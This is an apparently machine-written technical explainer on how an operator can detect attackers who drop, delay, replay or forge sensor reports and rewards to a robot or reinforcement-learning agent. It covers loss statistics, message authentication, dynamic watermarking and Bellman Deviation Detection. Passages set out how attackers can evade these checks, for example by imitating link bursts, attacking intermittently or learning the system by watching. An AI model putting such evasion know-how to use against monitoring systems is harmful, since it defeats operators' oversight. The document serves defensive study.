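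The operator therefore has to measure how long bursts usually last. The operator can also check what else arrived during the run. A closed door should block battery readings as well as event reports. If five button reports in a row are missing and the battery readings between them all arrived on time, a burst on the link is an unlikely explanation.

Research on wireless networks has used the correlation between packet losses to detect attackers. In an ad hoc network, devices pass along each other's packets, so a malicious device on the route can drop some of them. *Privacy-preserving and truthful detection of packet dropping attacks* (Shu and Krunz, 2015) considers a malicious device that knows which packets matter most and drops only a few. Because this adds about as many losses as the link causes on its own, detectors based on the loss rate perform poorly. Shu and Krunz instead use the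 correlation between losses to decide whether link errors alone could have caused them.

For example, suppose an attacker removes a further 2% of the reports sent over the robot's link, chosen for their content, at times unrelated to the link's bursts of losses. The total loss rate rises to about 4%, which the link could also reach on a bad day. But the share of losses followed immediately by another loss falls from 50% to 27%, because the attacker's removals usually stand alone. An operator who knows how bursty the link normally is can notice the drop without knowing what the loss rate should be that day.

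The method needs an accurate record of which packets went missing, and a malicious device could lie about what it received. Shu and Krunz use a homomorphic linear authenticator, a cryptographic scheme that lets an auditor check each device's claims without reading the packets. Devices can't defeat the scheme by colluding. Checking packets in blocks reduces computation but makes detection less accurate.

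In simulations, the method was significantly more accurate than conventional ones, including maximum-likelihood detection. It would presumably work less well against an attacker who imitates the link's bursts of missing reports. But that attacker would have to remove neighbouring reports whether or not they mattered, and would have less freedom to choose which ones to remove.

### A sudden start

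A loss rate that jumps from one hour to the next suggests human action, which could be an attack or a routine software update. Broken cables also cause sudden losses, while worn contacts and ageing batteries usually cause gradual ones. The operator can check the maintenance log for changes made when the losses began, then undo them and see whether the reports return. Losses without a sudden start may still come from an attacker, who can begin gradually or interfere only occasionally.

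Wald's test is slow to detect losses that begin long after monitoring starts. After 10,000 normal events, the score will have fallen to about −121. If the loss rate then rises to 5%, the score will take about 7,700 more events to reach 4.6. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) method shortens this delay by resetting the score to zero whenever it would become negative.

Each reset creates another chance of a false alarm, so the operator needs a higher threshold. A threshold of 9.2 gives one false alarm in 10,000 events and a delay of about 9.2/0.0163 ≈ 570 events, twice as long as in the one-off test.

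### Sequences that cannot occur

If the robot reports taking the object from the cabinet, but nobody received a report of the button press that unlocks the cabinet, the record must be incomplete or incorrect. The operator can tell from this gap that a report was due, even if the messages aren't numbered.

The operator can't tell from the gap alone who or what caused it. A link with 2% loss will cause a gap in about 2% of successful episodes. The missing report may also be late, somebody may have left the cabinet unlocked after the previous episode, or an attacker may have invented the later report instead of hiding the earlier one. The operator should wait for late messages, check the cabinet, and then count the gaps. If losses are independent, the probability that the link causes gaps in two successful episodes in a row is only 0.0004.

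This check can miss the most damaging attacks. If the robot stays at the button because it never receives a report, as Nodari's Cookie World agents did, it will never open the cabinet, so no later event will reveal that the report is missing.

### Three classes of missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing data into three classes by what affects the chance that a value is missing. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies these classes to agents with failing sensors, using the example of a doctor who treats a patient from incomplete measurements.

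| Class | What the probability of loss depends on | The doctor's case | The robot's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the situation | A loose thermometer sometimes fails | The link loses 2% of all reports |
| Missing at random | Only things that are still observed | Heart rate is missing more often at some recorded temperatures | Reports vanish more often in one room, and the operator knows where the robot is |
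| Missing not at random | Something that is itself missing | A temperature is missing because of its own value | A "damaged" report vanishes because it says "damaged" |

An attacker who reads reports and removes the inconvenient ones causes *selective loss*, in which the probability that a signal is lost depends on its content. Selective loss is a form of "missing not at random".

Selective loss is also the most misleading kind for the agent. Wendland and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model of its environment can ignore the causes of loss when it updates its beliefs, as long as data are missing at random or completely at random. The probabilities of loss then cancel out in Bayes' rule, but under selective loss they don't. In an example from the paper, a sensor reading goes missing 50% of the time if its value is x and 90% if it is y. If both values were equally likely beforehand,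 the probability of y after a missing reading is 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 64%, but an agent that assumed random loss would keep it at 50%.

### Why received reports cannot prove selective loss

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries, and a station at the destination should report each object as "intact" or "damaged". The operator receives 720 "intact" reports and 80 "damaged" reports. The other 200 reports are missing, and at least two explanations fit these counts.

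| | The link lost 20% at random | An attacker hid damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact objects | 900 | 720 |
| Damaged objects | 100 | 280 |
| "Intact" reports lost | 180 | 0 |
| "Damaged" reports lost | 20 | 200 |
| Reports received | 720 intact, 80 damaged | 720 intact, 80 damaged |

The received reports are the same in both cases, so the operator can't determine from them alone which explanation is right. More deliveries wouldn't help, because both explanations would still predict the same proportions. More generally, when data are missing not at random, statisticians can't recover the quantities they want from the observed data without further assumptions (*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, 2022). According to *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018), nobody can check a model of how data go missing against the data, because the check requires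 the missing values.

Received data can still rule out some innocent explanations. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes a chi-square test from 1988 that can show that data are not missing completely at random. Rubin's "missing at random" is untestable, but a test can refute a version defined for whole variables, though never confirm it. Suppose the robot's received weight readings tend to be higher when the camera image is missing, even after the operator accounts for everything that is always recorded. That would refute the whole-variable version, but it wouldn't show that an attacker had read anything.

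### Outside evidence

The operator can find out why the 200 delivery reports are missing by inspecting the objects. If the link lost the reports at random, about 10% of the objects will be damaged, and the chance that the first two inspected are both damaged is about 1%. If an attacker removed the reports to hide damage, all 200 will be damaged.

*An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (2022) presents a formal test of this kind, which uses logistic regression on augmented data. The operator could augment the robot's record with the inspection results. The test then checks whether a report's content helps predict if the report goes missing, after controlling for other known factors. If it doesn't, the relevant regression coefficient is zero.

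A separate record can also change the class of the loss. If a trustworthy counter on the button records every press, the operator knows which reports were due and what they should have contained, even if they were lost. The operator can then measure directly how often button reports disappear.

When a reward is missing, the state that follows the action is sometimes the only evidence of what the reward was. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) uses that state to estimate the missing reward. The method is designed to evaluate policies when rewards are missing not at random, rather than to find attackers. The paper tests it on simulated data and on hospital records of patients with sepsis.

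In the robot's case, suppose the reward is 1 for a successful delivery and 0 for a failed one. Where rewards did arrive, the next camera image showed an object on the shelf after 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Where rewards are missing, 70% of the next images show an object. The share of successes q among the missing rewards must then satisfy

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.7,

so q ≈ 0.71. If only 30% of the rewards that arrived in the same situation were successes, rewards for success are going missing more often than rewards for failure.

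This conclusion depends on assumptions that an attacker could break. Wei and colleagues assume that the next state is independent of whether the reward goes missing, given the current state, the action and the reward. An attacker who watches the robot's camera before deciding what to delete would violate this. They also assume that every possible reward sometimes arrives. If an attacker hid every success, the operator would have no examples from which to learn the 90% figure. An attacker who can alter the camera images can also falsify the evidence they provide.

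Selective loss does not prove an attack, even when the loss itself is proven. Wei and colleagues give the example of patients who skip questionnaires because their symptoms are getting worse. In online marketing, records of the most valuable purchases often go missing because customers switch from a phone to a computer, or because a large order triggers a manual review. A damaged object might knock the reporting station's cable loose. To blame an attacker, the operator has to find out how the reports disappeared, for instance by checking the route for altered software or by replacing the cable and seeing whether the losses continue.

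### Most alarms will be false

Attacks are rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose there is one attack in every 10,000 episodes, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1% per episode. In 10,000 episodes it will raise about 100 false alarms and 0.95 true ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is real is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094,

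or less than 1%. The mistake of overlooking how rare attacks are is known as the *base-rate fallacy*.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced this share only to 58%, so the false alarm rate mattered far more. Axelsson expected that staff who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

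Later measurements support this concern. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of a real security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct detections of activity with a legitimate business reason. A robot's operator should likewise expect many alarms that correctly detect missing reports caused by a broken sensor rather than an attacker.

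A detector can look better in tests than in use if the harmless test cases are too easy to tell from attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors for software agents built on language models. One detector, set to catch 80% of attacks, flagged 12% of ordinary runs but 39% of harmless runs that were harder to tell from attacks. When 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one. The robot's operator should therefore test a detector on episodes with flat batteries and dirty contacts as well as on normal ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting both *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, and *recall*, the share of attacks detected.

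An alarm based on missing reports should therefore trigger a second check before anyone discards data or accuses an intruder. Suppose this check also catches 95% of attacks, has a 1% false alarm rate, and makes errors independently of the first detector. If both raise an alarm, the probability of an attack rises from under 1% to 47%. If the second check's false alarm rate is instead 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 99%.

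The second check has to use evidence that a faulty aerial couldn't have affected, such as the button's counter, the event detector's own log or an inspection of the delivered objects. Two detectors that read the same reports aren't enough, because one faulty aerial would set off both. The second check can be slow and expensive, since the operator needs it for only about one episode in a hundred.

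## How can a feedback channel be built so that missing messages are noticed?

If an operator doesn't know that a report was due, they can't tell whether it was lost or the event never happened. The channel's designer can remove much of this uncertainty by adding a few bytes to each message and setting when messages must arrive. Vehicle manufacturers already do this for safety-related messages between a car's computers.

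### Sequence numbers

Suppose the robot's event detector sends ten reports, one per second, numbered 1 to 10, and something on the route drops number 7. The robot receives number 6 and, two seconds later, number 8. It can tell that exactly one report is missing, but not what that report contained. The gap in the numbers appears only when a later message arrives.

If the last three reports disappear instead, the robot receives numbers 1 to 7 and then nothing. The sequence has no gap, so the robot can't tell from the numbers whether the detector had more to send. If the robot is stuck at the button waiting for one of the missing reports, no later report will reveal the loss.

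The *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) from AUTOSAR, an alliance of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, sets out how a receiver should treat gaps in a series of messages. The sender increases a counter by one with each message. If the counter hasn't changed, the receiver records a repetition. If it has gone up by no more than a set limit, the result is "OK", and a larger jump is an error. With a limit of two, the loss of message 7 would pass as OK, and an attacker could drop every second message without causing a counter error.

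That tolerance makes sense for a speed reading that a sensor repeats many times a second, but it is a poor choice for a "button pressed" report that the detector sends once. The robot's software could still tolerate small gaps, as long as it logs every one for the operator.

Counters also wrap around. An 8-bit counter returns to 0 after 255, so the loss of exactly 256 messages in a row leaves no gap in the numbering. To detect that loss, the receiver has to notice that no messages are arriving.

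### Heartbeats and acknowledgements

A *heartbeat* is a message that a sender transmits at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened. The receiver raises an alarm if heartbeats stop for longer than a set time. AUTOSAR limits its protection to periodic or nearly periodic messages because a receiver that doesn't expect a message at a particular time may fail to detect that it is late or lost.

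Event reports are not periodic, but the designer can include a count of them in each heartbeat. In the second exchange, the next heartbeat would give a count of ten reports sent. The robot has received seven, so it can detect that three are missing. To hide this, an attacker must also block the heartbeats, and the robot will detect their absence.

A heartbeat can also repeat the information, such as "the button has been pressed four times". Losing one message hardly matters, because the next one also gives the total. Nodari's Symbol World agents withstood random loss for the same reason.

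The designer has to choose how long a silence to allow before raising an alarm. If the robot's link loses 2% of messages independently and the detector sends one heartbeat per second, an alarm set to go off after three missing heartbeats in a row will give a false alarm about every 35 hours. Waiting for a fourth delays detection by one second but reduces false alarms to about one every 74 days. False alarms are more frequent with either setting if losses come in bursts, and a jammed link and a flat battery trigger the same alarm.

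Acknowledgements make accidental loss rarer. The robot confirms every report, and the detector repeats any report that the robot hasn't confirmed. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of being lost, only 8 reports in a million fail to arrive after three attempts. The operator needed two missing button reports to raise an alarm in the earlier test for a vanished kind of report, but with acknowledgements one is enough. The detector's log will also list reports 8, 9 and 10 as unconfirmed, unless an attacker has forged the confirmations.

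### Message authentication

An attacker who can rewrite messages can drop report 7 and renumber the next three as 7, 8 and 9. The robot then receives an unbroken sequence from 1 to 9. If the attacker also changes the detector's heartbeat from "ten sent" to "nine sent", neither the numbering nor the count reveals the missing report.

AUTOSAR's specification for end-to-end protection deals with software faults, hardware faults and interference. Its checksum, called a cyclic redundancy check, detects bits that flip on the way, but it doesn't stop renumbering, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a changed message.

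A *message authentication code* is a tag that the sender calculates from the message, its number and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't calculate the right tag for a changed number, and a random guess at a 24-bit tag has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right. One of the three profiles in AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) uses a tag without a counter or time stamp. That tag protects each message's content, but an attacker can drop or repeat messages and every tag will still be correct.

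Some vehicle networks have so little room in each message that the sender transmits only the last few bits of the counter, and the receiver fills in the rest from its own count. With 4 bits, the receiver reconstructs the wrong number after 16 missing messages. It then checks each tag against that number and rejects genuine messages, so the disruption can outlast a short blockade. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a profile that lets the two sides resynchronise faster.

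Authentication can't make a message arrive. It forces an attacker to leave a gap or a silence, which the operator must then investigate.

### Time stamps and delayed rewards

If an attacker delays every message by five seconds, the sequence numbers still arrive in order and the tags are still correct. A time stamp covered by the same tag lets the receiver calculate each message's age and reject any message over an age limit, including an old one that an attacker has recorded and sent again. The sensor and receiver need clocks that agree, and an attacker can still hide delays shorter than the limit. Where the clocks are unreliable, the receiver can send the sensor a new random number and require it in the signed reply, because a reply recorded earlier can't contain that number.

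In the 2022 reward-delay experiments by Sarkar and colleagues, the attacker delayed rewards by at most eight steps. The agents ended with close to −21 points in Pong, the worst possible score, and close to zero in Breakout. Delaying every reward by eight steps, or picking one at random from the stored rewards, did about as much damage as a trained attack policy, and raising the limit to 16 steps made very little difference. Agents that had already learned to play well also lost their skill when they kept training on delayed rewards.

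More skilled attackers could choose what the agents learned. Sarkar and colleagues picked situations in which a good player would move and tried to teach the agents to stay still in them. Their methods succeeded much more often than random delays did, though their attacker could read the agents' memory.

Time stamps helped little because the agent used them only to check the order of the rewards. A reward that arrives four steps late passes this check as long as no earlier reward arrives after it. In Pong, the attack still brought the score down to about −20 with time stamps. A stricter agent would require each reward to carry the number of the step that earned it and would pair it only with that step. The number would have to come from the sensor or from protected hardware, since the attacker in the study controlled when the reward software ran.

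Sarkar and colleagues didn't test this stricter check. They concluded that exact timing matters as well as order, and that a remedy would often need hardware support. Wu and colleagues cite the attack in their 2025 survey, but no published follow-up appears to test a defence against it.

### A second sensor and a protected log

The event detector numbers each report it sends. If it fails to recognise a button press, it sends no report and uses no number, so the robot finds no gap in the sequence. A second sensor, such as a counter wired to the button, can reveal the missing event.

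Two sensors will sometimes disagree by accident. If each misses 2% of presses independently, they will disagree on about 4% of presses, so a run of disagreements is much stronger evidence of interference than a single one. With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but a third sensor allows a majority vote. None of this works if the sensors share a cable, a power supply or a software update that an attacker can reach.

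The sender's log is an easier second record to keep, but an intruder can edit it. Deleting a log's final entries, which research on secure logging calls *truncation*, poses the same problem as losing the last three messages. Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal truncation, because the remaining entries are all genuine.

One way to detect deleted entries is to send the number of entries to another machine at regular intervals. Another is to keep a single tag that covers the whole log. After each new entry, the logging software uses a secret key to update the tag, then replaces the key and erases the old versions of both. If an intruder later deletes the last three entries, the tag no longer matches the log, and the intruder can't reconstruct the earlier tag that would match. The intruder can still add false entries after the break-in, because they have the current key.

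Vehicle standards have only recently added authentication to security reports. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Protocol* (2025) introduced optional authentication codes and signatures in its November 2025 release.

### Watermarks in the robot's own actions

In a *replay attack*, an attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back later, while something different is actually happening. Counters and time stamps expose the attack if the replayed messages were already numbered and signed, but not if the attacker feeds old images into the camera's software before the software numbers and signs them.

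The robot's behaviour may not reveal the replay either. A trained policy usually issues the same command whenever it receives the same image, so during a replay the robot repeats the commands it gave when the attacker made the recording. The replayed images then appear to show the effects of those commands.

*Physical watermarking*, or *dynamic watermarking*, breaks this agreement. The defender adds a small, secret random signal to each command and checks whether the feedback responds to it. Mo and Sinopoli published an early study of defences against replay in 2009, and engineers have since applied watermarks to vehicles and machine tools.

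Suppose the robot is holding its gripper steady in front of the cabinet. At each step it commands a correction for the error it sees, and the software adds a secret movement e. Vibration adds a disturbance w, so the gripper moves by command + e + w. The software then calculates a residual:

residual = observed movement − command − e.

With honest images, the residual is just w, which has nothing to do with e. In a replay, the observed movement contains the secret and the disturbance from the time of the recording, so

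residual = old w + old e − e.

The present secret now appears in the residual with a minus sign. Whenever the software pushes the gripper to the right, the gripper in the images seems to fall short by the same amount. One step is not enough evidence, because the vibration could have caused the difference, but over many steps the residual and the secret are negatively correlated. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) uses the same residual for linear systems in general, and notes that a stronger secret signal makes detection easier but control worse.

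The table shows this trade-off for vibration with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The detection times are for a correlation test that has a 1% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of catching the replay.

| Standard deviation of the secret movement | Correlation during a replay | Steps needed to detect it | Mean squared position error in normal operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No signal to test | Not detectable this way | 4 mm² |
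| 1 mm | −0.41 | About 90 | 5 mm² |
| 2 mm | −0.58 | About 40 | 8 mm² |

The robot suffers this loss of performance all the time, whether or not anyone attacks it. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a way to weigh detection against lost performance for nonlinear systems without redesigning the controller. Another approach is to vary the signal's strength. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to do this in machine tools, taking into account the detector's current estimate of how likely an attack is.

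In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a simulated robot arm that used camera images to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm. Since no simple formula predicts an image, they trained one network to compress each image into 64 numbers and another to predict how those numbers would change after a given command. The detector compared four steps of predictions with the images that arrived and updated its estimate of the probability of an attack.

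Without a watermark, the detector caught none of 30 replays. With one, its estimate crossed the alarm threshold after the attack began in all 30, though in one run it had also crossed before the attack began. In the other 29, the median delay was 1.23 seconds, or about 37 camera frames. When the detector could also stop the robot arm, the number of runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm fell from 20 of 30 to none.

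The detector's weak point is false alarms, since with the watermark it also flagged 6 of 30 attack-free runs, compared with none without the watermark. At that rate, if one run in 10,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real. A false alarm here can stop the robot in the middle of its task. The rate might be acceptable if an alarm only triggered a quick second check.

Ordinary disturbances can cause false alarms too. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues simulated an autonomous vehicle in wind, which can push a car the same way for a long time (*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, 2017). Badly designed tests could not distinguish the wind from an attack on the sensors, but theirs could because they included a model of the wind.

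An agent that chooses from a short list of actions can't adjust an action such as "turn left" by a small amount, but it can occasionally take a random action instead. *Dynamic Watermarking for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Tang, Song and Gupta, 2025) develops a watermark for such agents, which first appeared in *A Dynamic Watermarking Algorithm for Finite Markov Decision Problems* (2021). The algorithm mixes a share β of random actions into the policy, and the loss of performance grows with β.

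For example, suppose the robot can move in four directions, its moves never fail, and it picks a direction at random on 5% of steps. A recording will match a random move by chance about one time in four. In 100 steps the robot makes about five random moves, and the chance that the recording matches all five is about 0.1%. If each wrong move adds two steps, a 15-step delivery takes about one step longer on average.

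The method depends on keeping the signal secret, because an attacker who sees it in time can produce images that respond to it. Rani and Franceschetti (2023) note in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who knows exactly how the system works and sees the agent's actions would be undetectable.

### Deliberate probes

A defender can also cause an event on purpose and check that the report arrives. A maintenance worker might press the robot's button at random times, or a small motor could do it automatically. If an attacker hides a random 20% of button reports and accidental loss is negligible, 14 test presses give a 95% chance that at least one report goes missing.

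A probe must look like a real event. If the test presses always come at midnight, or their reports contain the word "test", an attacker can let those reports through and hide the reports of real presses. Probes can also change the task. In Nodari's Cookie World, a test press would replace the cookie and could undo the agent's progress. The operator would therefore have to test between episodes, and would miss an attacker who interferes only during episodes.

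### False reports from a trusted source

Numbers, time stamps and tags protect a message only after the sensor or event detector has created it. If an attacker covers the button's indicator light or replaces the image-recognition program, the detector may report that nothing happened. It will still number the report correctly, sign it with the right key and deliver it on time. An attacker who controls the detector's computer can usually make it sign any message.

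A second sensor can reveal the false report only if the attacker doesn't control that sensor too. A watermark can expose false images only if the attacker can't see the secret or work out how the scene should respond. Even then, the defender has to trust some measurement. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the arm's own position and velocity readings are genuine, and their emergency stop uses those readings to bring the arm to rest.

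## Can an agent detect interference when its value predictions fail?

An agent that has learned a task can predict roughly how much reward should follow each of its actions. If an attacker feeds it invented states or withholds its rewards, those predictions may fail. But they are never exactly right, so the agent needs a threshold for when an error is large enough to suggest interference. In 2023 Rani and Franceschetti proposed a test, Bellman Deviation Detection, for detecting attackers who watch a system until they can imitate it.

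### Attackers who learn by watching

A watermark can expose a replayed recording, but an attacker who has learned how the system behaves can invent readings that respond to new commands. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of attack. The attacker first watches the commands and sensor readings without changing anything, then takes over both, sending harmful commands to the machine and invented readings to its controller.

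Their simplest system has one number as its state. At each step,

next reading = a × reading + command + noise.

The controller knows a, but the attacker has to estimate it and invents readings with the estimate â instead. When the controller subtracts the reading it expected, what remains is

noise + (â − a) × reading.

In normal operation only the noise remains, so extra variance reveals the attacker's mistake. The controller raises an alarm if the variance differs from its normal level by more than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.1 and the invented readings have a mean square of 1, the paper's bound gives an attacker who has watched for 20 steps at least a 23% chance of staying hidden in the long run. The chance is at least 82% after 50 steps and at least 98% after 100. In the paper's simulations, an attacker who had watched for only 8 steps escaped detection more often than one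 who replayed a 20-step recording.

A watermark doesn't help here, because this attacker sees the commands. Khojasteh and colleagues instead add random commands that make it harder for the attacker to estimate *a*. This made the attacker less successful in simulations, but they warn that strong noise can speed up some learning methods.

Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, calculated how fast the evidence builds up. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the attacker's estimate is off by 0.1, each step supplies about 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats, so the controller needs around 920 steps to collect the 4.6 nats that correspond to odds of 100 to 1. An attacker with half that error can hide four times as long, and one who has learned the system perfectly can't be detected.

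Both papers assume that the controller knows exactly how the system works. Many reinforcement-learning agents have no such model, only a Q-function.

### How Bellman Deviation Detection works

The agent first learns its Q-function from clean feedback. The method then monitors later feedback in four steps.

1. After each action, it calculates the deviation d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γ · V̂(s′). Here Q̂ is the learned Q-function and V̂(s′) is its highest value in the new state. This is the temporal-difference error with its sign reversed.
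2. It averages the deviations separately for each pair of state and action.
3. It discards the averages of pairs that the agent has rarely visited.
4. It raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper limit on the error of Q̂ at any pair.

A single deviation from a predicted value is weak evidence of interference when rewards are noisy or an action can lead to several states. Averaging deviations reduces that noise, and doing so separately for each state-action pair stops a positive deviation at one pair from cancelling a negative one at another.

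The threshold follows from the Bellman equation, which describes the correct values Q* and V*:

Q*(s, a) = average of [r + γV*(s′)].

After many clean visits, the average deviation approaches Q̂(s, a) − average of [r + γV̂(s′)]. By the Bellman equation, the average reward is Q*(s, a) minus γ times the average of V*(s′). Substituting this gives

[Q̂(s, a) − Q*(s, a)] + γ × average of [V*(s′) − V̂(s′)].

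The first bracket is at most ε in size, by the definition of ε. The second is also at most ε, because if no Q-value is wrong by more than ε, the highest Q-value in a state can't be either. The average deviation is therefore at most ε + γε = (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.14.

The 2023 version also needed an estimate of how badly the attacker imitates the system, which a defender is unlikely to know. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) removed this requirement, so the threshold depends only on the agent's own error.

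### When detection is guaranteed

An imperfect imitation gets the frequencies of some states wrong. Suppose the robot drives towards the cabinet, reaching it 60% of the time and otherwise stopping short. Being at the cabinet is worth 10, stopping short is worth 5, and the move itself earns no reward. The next state is then worth 8 on average. If the attacker believes the robot arrives only half the time, the invented states are worth 7.5 on average. This difference of 0.5 shifts the deviation by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

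This shift is the *value drift* of the state-action pair. In general, it is the true average of r + γV*(s′) minus the average under the attacker's imitation. The *minimum value drift*, Φmin, is the smallest absolute drift over all state-action pairs.

The agent's own error can hide up to 0.14 of the drift, and what remains must still exceed the threshold of 0.14. Rani and Franceschetti therefore guarantee detection if

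Φmin > 2(1 + γ)ε,

which is 0.28 in this example. The robot's drift of 0.2 is too small for the guarantee. If the attacker believed that the robot arrived only 40% of the time, the drift would be 0.4, which is large enough.

The paper calls this condition necessary and sufficient, but its proof only shows that it is sufficient. The proof compares the highest average possible without an attack to the lowest average possible with one. The detector uses the largest average, so one badly imitated pair is enough to trigger it. For example, if the attacker imitates one pair perfectly and another with a drift of 3, Φmin is zero and the condition fails. The average at the second pair will still settle at 2.86 or more, far above the threshold.

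Φmin is useful if nobody knows which pairs the agent will visit, since the agent might visit only the pair with the smallest drift. If the agent's policy is known, it is better to require the largest drift among its frequently visited pairs to exceed 0.28. The 2023 paper was closer to this condition because it bounded the largest deviation.

The choice matters because Φmin can easily be zero. If an action always has the same result, an attacker who has seen that result once can imitate it perfectly. One such action in the task voids the guarantee, even if the attacker imitates the results of all other actions badly.

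The method also can't detect a change that leaves values equal. If reaching the cabinet and stopping short were both worth 7, the drift would be zero whatever the attacker believed, so an attacker could report the wrong position every time without affecting the averages.

A detector that monitors the states themselves can catch such a change. *DARLING* (2026) runs separate change detectors on the rewards of each state and action and on how often each possible next state follows. It also makes the agent explore at regular intervals so that rarely visited state-action pairs get checked. With 11 states and 3 actions, DARLING needs up to 396 detectors for each stage of an episode, while Bellman Deviation Detection keeps only 33 averages. DARLING is designed for environments that change by themselves, and it responds to a change by restarting the agent's learning.

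### Attacks that stop and start

If the attacker interferes on only a fraction ν of steps, the clean steps dilute the drift. Rani and Franceschetti show that the condition becomes

ν × Φmin > 2(1 + γ)ε.

| Share of steps attacked | Φmin must exceed (γ = 0.4, ε = 0.1) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 28 |

The last row can be impossible to satisfy. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, no state can be worth more than 5/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 8.3, so no drift can reach 28. The guarantee then never covers an attacker who interferes on 1% of steps.

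The proof assumes that the attacker interferes equally often at every pair, but a real attacker might interfere only at the cabinet. Those attacks could affect just 2% of all steps but every visit to the cabinet, so the averages there would show the full drift. The relevant fraction is therefore the share of visits attacked at each pair.

If an attack begins long after monitoring does, the earlier clean visits also dilute its effect on the average. The paper proves that a delayed start makes no difference in the long run, but the delay in detection can be long. After 10,000 clean visits to a pair, an attack with a drift of 1 needs about 3,900 more visits to move the average by 0.28. If the operator averages only the last 500 visits, 140 attacked visits are enough, but the average is noisier and causes more false alarms.

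### Missing rewards

In both papers the attacker invents states. The same reasoning extends to an attacker who only drops rewards, though the papers don't include this case. Suppose a certain action earns a reward of r, the attacker drops it with probability q, and the software records a 0 instead. The states are genuine, so the only change is that the average reward falls by qr and the average deviation rises by qr. Detection is guaranteed once

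qr > 2(1 + γ)ε.

With r = 5, γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, q must exceed 0.28/5 = 5.6%. For the delivery robot, with a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the attacker would have to drop about 20% of rewards.

If the rewards vary, the shift is the average amount of reward lost per visit. An attacker who drops only the largest rewards therefore causes a bigger shift than a link that loses the same number at random. If the agent learned over a link that lost 2% of rewards, its Q-function already reflects that loss, and only further losses cause a shift. A delayed reward affects two averages: it raises the deviation where the agent earned the reward and lowers it where the reward arrives.

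The operator needs a frozen copy of the Q-function for this monitoring. An agent that keeps learning will adjust its predictions to the missing rewards, and the deviation will fade.

### How much experience the test needs

The guarantees hold only as the number of visits to each pair grows without limit, and the threshold leaves no margin for noise in a finite sample. Suppose the deviations have a standard deviation of 2, there are 33 pairs, and the agent's Q-function is exactly right. After 330 clean visits to a pair, its average deviation has about a 20% chance of exceeding 0.14 from noise alone. With 33 such averages, a false alarm is almost certain. To reduce the chance of any false alarm to 1%, the agent would need about 2,700 visits to each pair, or roughly 88,000 steps if it visits them all equally often.

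The paper allows noise with infinite variance and presents this as a strength. The averages still converge, but they can take much longer, and the paper doesn't specify how many visits a pair needs before its average is reliable enough for the detector to use.

Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a random walk along a row of 11 positions. The agent's reward is 5 in the middle and falls to zero at the ends. The agent can step left, step right or stay, but the move works as intended only 60% of the time. Otherwise, it lands one or two positions off. In one demonstration, the agent had learned for 5,000 steps and the attacker had watched for 1,000. The largest average stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it during one.

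They then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times. The agent detected the attack more often the longer it had learned and less often the longer the attacker had watched. On a plot of the two learning times, a straight line separated the region where detection usually succeeded from the region where it usually failed. The learning time the agent needs therefore grows in proportion to the attacker's.

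The theory predicts this line. The attacker can imitate the system by counting how often each state follows each action, and the error in the estimated frequencies is inversely proportional to the square root of the time spent watching. The error of the agent's Q-function shrinks at the same rate as the agent learns. If the attacker watches four times as long, the drift halves, and the agent has to learn for four times as long to halve ε.

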